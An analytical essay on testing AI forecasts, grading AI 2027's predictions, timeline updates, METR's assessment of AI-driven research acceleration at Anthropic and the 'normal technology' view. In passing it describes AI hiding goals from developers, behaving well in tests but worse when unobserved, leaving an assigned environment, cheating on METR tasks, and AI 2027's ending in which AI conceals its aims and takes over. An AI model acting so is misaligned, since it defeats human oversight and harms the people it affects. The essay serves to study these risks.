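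A single repeat shows that one round of fixes was not enough, but it does not show that correction fails. Early aeroplanes also kept crashing while engineers were making them safer. We would learn more from the rate of serious incidents per hour of agent use, adjusted for how much freedom the agents had. If that rate falls over several generations of increasingly capable agents, trial and error is probably working.

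### What would change an optimist's mind

Barnett and colleagues do not list observations that would change their minds, but their argument depends on several expectations that could turn out to be wrong:

- **Problems appear early.** They would have to reconsider if a model that had seemed well behaved at every earlier stage suddenly became much more dangerous after a modest increase in ability.
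- **Developers notice them.** A hidden goal that remained undetected through several rounds of testing would count against this, especially if developers discovered it only by accident.
- **Fixes last.** If developers removed a problem in one model and it kept returning in stronger ones, they would have evidence that they were treating symptoms.
- **Tests predict behaviour outside them.** S.K. thinks that leading models probably already know when people are testing them. If they behave well in tests and much worse when they believe nobody is watching, a good test result would mean little.

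Optimists would have to set a threshold for each of these in advance. For example, they could commit to supporting a pause if the same kind of serious incident happened in three successive generations after developers claimed to have fixed it. Pessimists could commit to lowering their estimates if three generations passed without such an incident.

An AI company could also stake its reputation on a prediction. It might announce that its next model will never leave its assigned environment during a year of testing by outsiders, and agree beforehand on who decides whether it has. Optimists and pessimists would both have to consider the prediction important, and a failure would have to be obvious enough for the public and politicians to take seriously. A company has little commercial reason to make such a promise. If it were willing to do so only for trivial tasks, we would at least learn how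 much confidence it had in its own methods.

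## AI 2027 as a forecast that can be graded

*AI 2027*, a forecast published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, puts dates and numbers on a path to superintelligence. It tells the story of OpenBrain, an invented American company that uses AI to speed up its own research. AI takes over OpenBrain's programming around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The story has two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival and loses control of its AI, which kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and a few people stay in charge.

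Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Many people took the scenario seriously because of a 2021 blog post in which Kokotajlo predicted the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* credits him with getting nearly all of it right. He did expect the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, when it actually did so in late 2022, and he predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never came.

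In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that writing the scenario meant trading plausibility against detail. If a scenario makes 15 independent predictions and each has an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all 15 do is only about 3.5%. We therefore learn little from seeing that events have departed from the story somewhere, and more from grading its claims one at a time.

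### What the authors committed themselves to

| Kind of claim | Examples | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Dated quantities | AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, by mid-2025; the leading AI company is worth $2.5 trillion in 2026 | Compare with published figures |
| Dated events | AI agents appear in mid-2025 but few people use them; China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 | Ask a judge |
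| The outcome | AI conceals its aims and takes over | Nobody knows how to before it happens |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project judged the dated events themselves. They counted the prediction about agents as correct. They had given OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, but found that the real leader was at most two months ahead. By August 2026 they had seen no sign that China had merged its AI projects, so they judged that prediction wrong.

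Some events were described too vaguely for a clear verdict. In the scenario, companies update their models "frequently", which one reader had taken to mean every day or week. Incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 also no longer happen in ordinary use. A footnote excludes cases in which users provoked the AI, and the authors were unsure whether Grok's "MechaHitler" episode counted, because users had only partly provoked it.

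The scenario's outcome is even harder to grade. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong pointed out that, unlike a benchmark, the claim that a model is aligned can't be scored until something goes badly wrong. Accurate predictions of the dated quantities are therefore evidence about the speed of AI progress, but only slight evidence about takeover.

### Turning a missed number into a pace

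The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) asks how fast the world is moving compared with the scenario. In simple cases the answer is

pace = (time the scenario took to reach a value) / (time the world took)

OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI reached it in October, after six months, so the real pace was 2/6, or about 33%, of the predicted one. AI 2027 also predicted that scores on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. That is a gain of 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or about 19% of the predicted pace if we assume steady improvement. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

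After grouping the predictions into categories, the authors arrived at a pace of 58–66%, summarised as 65%. Averaging the predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors prefer the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, while their main uncertainty is about what AI will be able to do with a given amount of it. That argument is reasonable, but a less scrupulous group could have chosen whichever average it preferred.

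They then stretch the rest of the story by the same factor. Counting from April 2025, or 2025.25,

new date = 2025.25 + (date in the scenario − 2025.25) / pace

| Pace | AI takes over programming | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | start of 2027 | end of 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 60% | March 2028 | November 2029 |

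The authors expected computing power and staff numbers to grow more slowly later on, and adjusting for this moved the 65% dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Stretching the scenario's timeline assumes that a delay keeps growing. If the world instead started six months behind the scenario and then moved at the scenario's speed, it would have covered half the distance after a year. The formula would then give a pace of 50% and a date of late 2028 for automated programming, although it would actually arrive in mid-2027. Something like this happened with "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up work. The AI Futures Project explains that the scenario's starting value was too high because METR had not yet published a trial in which programmers took longer when they could use AI. In a comment at Second Thoughts, one of the authors attributed uplift's low score of 17% mostly to this revised starting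 point rather than to slow growth since.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%, and used 75% for its calculations. Some of the increase may come from changes in what the project graded. It removed the late-2025 predictions about computing power and the mid-2025 benchmarks, including SWE-bench, where the forecast had missed badly. It also split uplift into separate public and internal estimates.

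AI 2027's largest error concerned how prominent AI would be to the public. The survey the forecasters had chosen to measure this showed no progress, and they wondered if they should have picked a different measure, since AI seemed much more prominent to them. In the discussion under *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a commenter trusted the survey more than the forecasters' impression, because they mostly meet people interested in AI. One forecaster conceded that outsiders should trust it too if they know nothing else. He also passed on a suggestion to leave the question out when calculating the pace of progress, because public attention doesn't make AI improve faster. The suggestion is sensible, but it would have been more convincing before the result was known, and the prediction still belongs in any assessment of the whole scenario.

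### Dates that move

Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their forecasts several times. For most of 2026 they forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", meaning AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The table gives the date by which each man put the chance at 50%.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
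| 2025, for a slightly stronger "superhuman coder" | about 2028 (2027 when the writing began) | 2030 |
| Start of 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |

The dates moved later during 2025, when SWE-bench scores rose slowly and METR's trial led the forecasters to lower their estimate of uplift. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them earlier and put the doubling time of METR's measure of task length at 4 to 4.5 months, compared with about seven months over 2019–2025. Lifland's two 2026 dates come from AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August both men's forecasts moved slightly earlier again.

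In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave forecasts for a harder milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without AI. All the forecasters, including Kokotajlo, now thought it would probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

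A forecaster who never moved their dates would be ignoring the evidence, though people sometimes mock forecasters for moving them. But a forecast becomes unfalsifiable if its date is pushed back as fast as time passes. This happened for a while in 2025, when Kokotajlo's date moved from about 2028 to late 2029 in less than a year. Both men's dates have since moved earlier. The dates' movement in both directions also matters, because a forecaster who can predict that next year's date will be later should already have made this year's later.

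The old forecasts can still fail after the authors replace them. Kokotajlo's August distribution, the most aggressive of the group's, gave a less than 4% chance that AI would make overall progress at least 1.7 times as fast by November. In November the authors concluded that it had. This result would have favored a rival model that gave it a 40% chance over Kokotajlo's by a factor of more than ten. The authors said their model had been wrong and considered several possible reasons without settling on one, so they faced Duhem's problem of not knowing which assumption to give up.

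The newer forecasts are harder to refute, partly because since August they have been conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. This is a natural way to separate technology from politics, but OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, and a forecaster whose predicted date passes uneventfully could blame a pause. The forecasters can prevent this by specifying beforehand what counts as a slowdown and how much delay it would excuse, so that a two-week pause can't be used to explain a two-year error.

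The milestones also depend on whether a company would rather fire all its programmers or give up AI, and no company is likely to try either as an experiment. A reader of the August update asked how a measured speed-up could ever establish that programmers were dispensable, since AI could speed up their work enormously and still be unable to do some essential part of it. A judge would need an observable substitute, such as a major project that AI completes with no human programming.

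The disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland is also partly uncheckable. In a comment for the AI Futures Project, Lifland attributes much of the disagreement to "vibes", meaning that Kokotajlo just feels that progress in coding agents will lead to an automated coder sooner. Another year of data may not narrow their ranges either. The AI Futures Project expects its uncertainty to fall on average, but says it could grow if progress is slow, because the remaining probability would spread over more years.

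### When AI speeds up AI research

AI 2027 moves from automated programming to superintelligence within a year because better AI improves AI research, which then produces even better AI. Whether this process accelerates depends on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

Suppose that each doubling of all the research done so far yields *r* doublings of software quality, where software of twice the quality gets the same result from half the computing power. Suppose also that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Research then speeds up in proportion to software quality. Each time total research doubles, the next doubling requires twice as much work, but the work goes 2ʳ times as fast. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

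2 / 2ʳ = 2^(1−r)

If the first doubling takes six months, the following ones take:

| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 7.4 months | 9.1 months | 11.2 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.5 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

When *r* is above 1, growth accelerates, and the formula gives infinitely many doublings in a finite time, about 20 months for *r* = 1.5. Physical limits would stop this long before then. When *r* is below 1, AI still improves, but more and more slowly unless people add chips.

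The formula leaves out anything that AI can't speed up. If AI did 80% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go only five times as fast. Experiments also need computing power, and better programmers don't create more of it. For this reason, the AI Futures Project expects a doubling of programming speed to speed up AI research as a whole by much less than a factor of two. The blogger and researcher Tom Davidson's simple model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if a "software-only singularity" (in effect, *r* above 1) is possible.

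Kokotajlo's August forecast of an automated coder uses a simpler calculation. He assumes that coding uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. He put uplift at 2 and thought an automated coder would correspond to 20, so the quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Here is how the date changes with the starting values:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder |
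|---|---|---|
| 2, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 4, the average reported by Anthropic's staff in April | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months, the rate suggested by staff surveys | November 2027 |
| 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound | 5 months | spring 2030 |

By his own figures, uplift should reach 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June, so people could test this forecast long before 2028 if they had a reliable measure of uplift. His lower bound comes from a later METR study, which found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to risk having to work without it.

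The authors also predicted the date from revenue and from METR's measure of task length, and got similar answers. Kokotajlo took this as a reason for somewhat more confidence, but it is a weak reason because the same people chose the inputs to all three methods. They acknowledge that they could have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

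### Measuring the speed-up at Anthropic

Anthropic had set a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that governs its safety precautions. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if AI capabilities are improving at twice the fastest rate that the company sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if this is plausibly due to AI and not to more computing power or other inputs. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe it had reached this threshold, and then invited METR to check.

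METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* came out on 5 November 2026. It compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 until then, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

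It is unclear whether this meets the threshold. If AI accounts for 80% of a twofold speed-up, measured in doublings, it multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.8, or about 1.7, the figure that Lifland and colleagues use. That falls short if Anthropic's policy requires AI alone to double the rate, but it meets the threshold if the total rate must double with AI as the main cause, though the margin of error is large. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the report, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Setting a threshold in advance is much better than having none, but the policy also needs a rule for borderline estimates.

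The acceleration may have other causes. METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply scaled up training faster. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thought that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. The acceleration is also smaller when METR includes models from every developer. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts that speed-up at a factor of 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier progress might have been understated, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the true speed-up is 1.4 and AI accounts for the same 80% of it, AI's contribution is only about 1.3.

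The forecasters' sudden change of mind in November rests largely on this report. Lifland and colleagues calculate that an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 puts the world five months ahead of the scenario, though they had put it well behind in August. If the speed-up were 1.3, there would have been much less acceleration for their model to explain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi found it odd that so many people were surprised, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing such a speed-up for months. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he agreed with the direction of the forecasters' change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

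A speed-up also doesn't measure *r*, because progress can accelerate for a while even when *r* is below 1 if AI gradually takes over more of the research. To estimate *r*, researchers would need to know how much research went into each improvement and whether later improvements required more. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but readers can't examine its analysis because Anthropic redacted it.

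Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both concerns are real, and the public now has to trust METR's judgement about data that Anthropic collected, selected and partly withheld. Anthropic's incentives are mixed, since rapid progress appeals to investors before a share offering but also triggers expensive precautions.

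Staff surveys are even weaker evidence. Users of Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Even if they were right about their own tasks, the company's overall progress had only doubled.

### A yardstick that wears out

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR defines length by how long the task would take a skilled person. It also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter because the model must succeed more often. The 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026.

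The AI Futures Project's grade for this prediction depends on which version of its forecast one uses. The 80% horizon for coding was moving at 104% of the pace expected from a central path of the group's 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace in the graph the group originally published, which contained an error. The group was right to report both figures, because readers saw the original graph in 2025.

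Long horizons are becoming harder to measure. In May 2026 METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. For one model it obtained 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. The highest figure is about 25 times the lowest, a gap of more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. The 2025 model's prediction of an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026 may therefore never be graded reliably.

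A forecast of a "one-year" horizon also means little unless it specifies the type of task and the success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50% horizons of years or even decades by the end of 2026 for programming tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. For the same tasks, it predicts a 90% horizon closer to hours or days.

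In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and technologist Ramez Naam compares these figures with data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. He finds that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for faulty tools and badly specified tasks. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, and he says the original *AI 2027* forecast overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

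Part of this gap was expected. METR times people who are generally skilled but new to the particular problem, and an expert on the project may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten would reduce the discrepancies to factors of about four and three. Naam also points out that exponential growth closes large gaps quickly, since a hundredfold gap is less than seven doublings. At four months per doubling, that takes a little over two years.

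Naam's more important claim is that the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly than the forecasts. He bases this on OpenAI's data from June to October 2026. That is a short period, and staff may have given AI harder tasks as it improved. If the slow growth continues, it will be strong evidence against the scenario's path to an AI that works alone. It would be weaker evidence against a speed-up like the one METR reported, because people can direct AI through thousands of short tasks. Naam's data also come from the companies, though OpenAI has published far more detail than Anthropic.

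### AI as a normal technology

Some of the scenario's critics have made their own forecasts. FutureSearch (2025), which helped write the scenario's timelines forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as its co-authors did, which implies about 33% of the pace they expected. The measured pace has so far been closer to the main forecast, although FutureSearch could still be right if the last steps to full automation are slower. *My AI Predictions for 2027* forecasts that by the end of 2027 nothing especially scary will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". METR's report is already evidence against the second prediction, unless "meaningfully" requires AI to improve itself without people.

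Narayanan and Kapoor present a more general alternative in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change how they work and learn what is safe. Electric power took about forty years to show up clearly in productivity figures because owners had to redesign their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to unfold over decades too, with people staying in control.

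"AI as Normal Technology" also predicts, more narrowly, that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting events such as elections. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Anyone can test the forecasting claim by giving AI systems and people the same questions. The persuasion claim needs a clearer standard for what counts as acting against one's own interests, because someone an AI persuades to give money to charity may be glad they did.

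Benchmark scores do little to decide between this view and *AI 2027*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that people who expect the same scores, such as Lifland and the founders of Mechanize, can still disagree about when AI will match humans, because some of them think benchmarks are a poor guide to the timing. Revenue is more relevant, since customers pay only for AI they have adopted. It has grown faster than the scenario predicted, which is some evidence against slow adoption, but a company can earn billions from programmers while most other professions hardly change.

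The year 2027 will be a better test, though not an equally severe one for both sides. Suppose one forecaster gives a 60% chance to a superhuman AI researcher arriving that year, and a believer in normal technology gives it 2%. If it arrives, the likelihood ratio in favour of the first forecaster is 30. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.4/0.98, or about 0.41, so the odds on her view fall by only a little more than half. Her view could remain credible after that without her having to explain away the miss. But if both gave the same probabilities for 2028 and it again didn't arrive, the odds on her view would be down to about a sixth of their original value.
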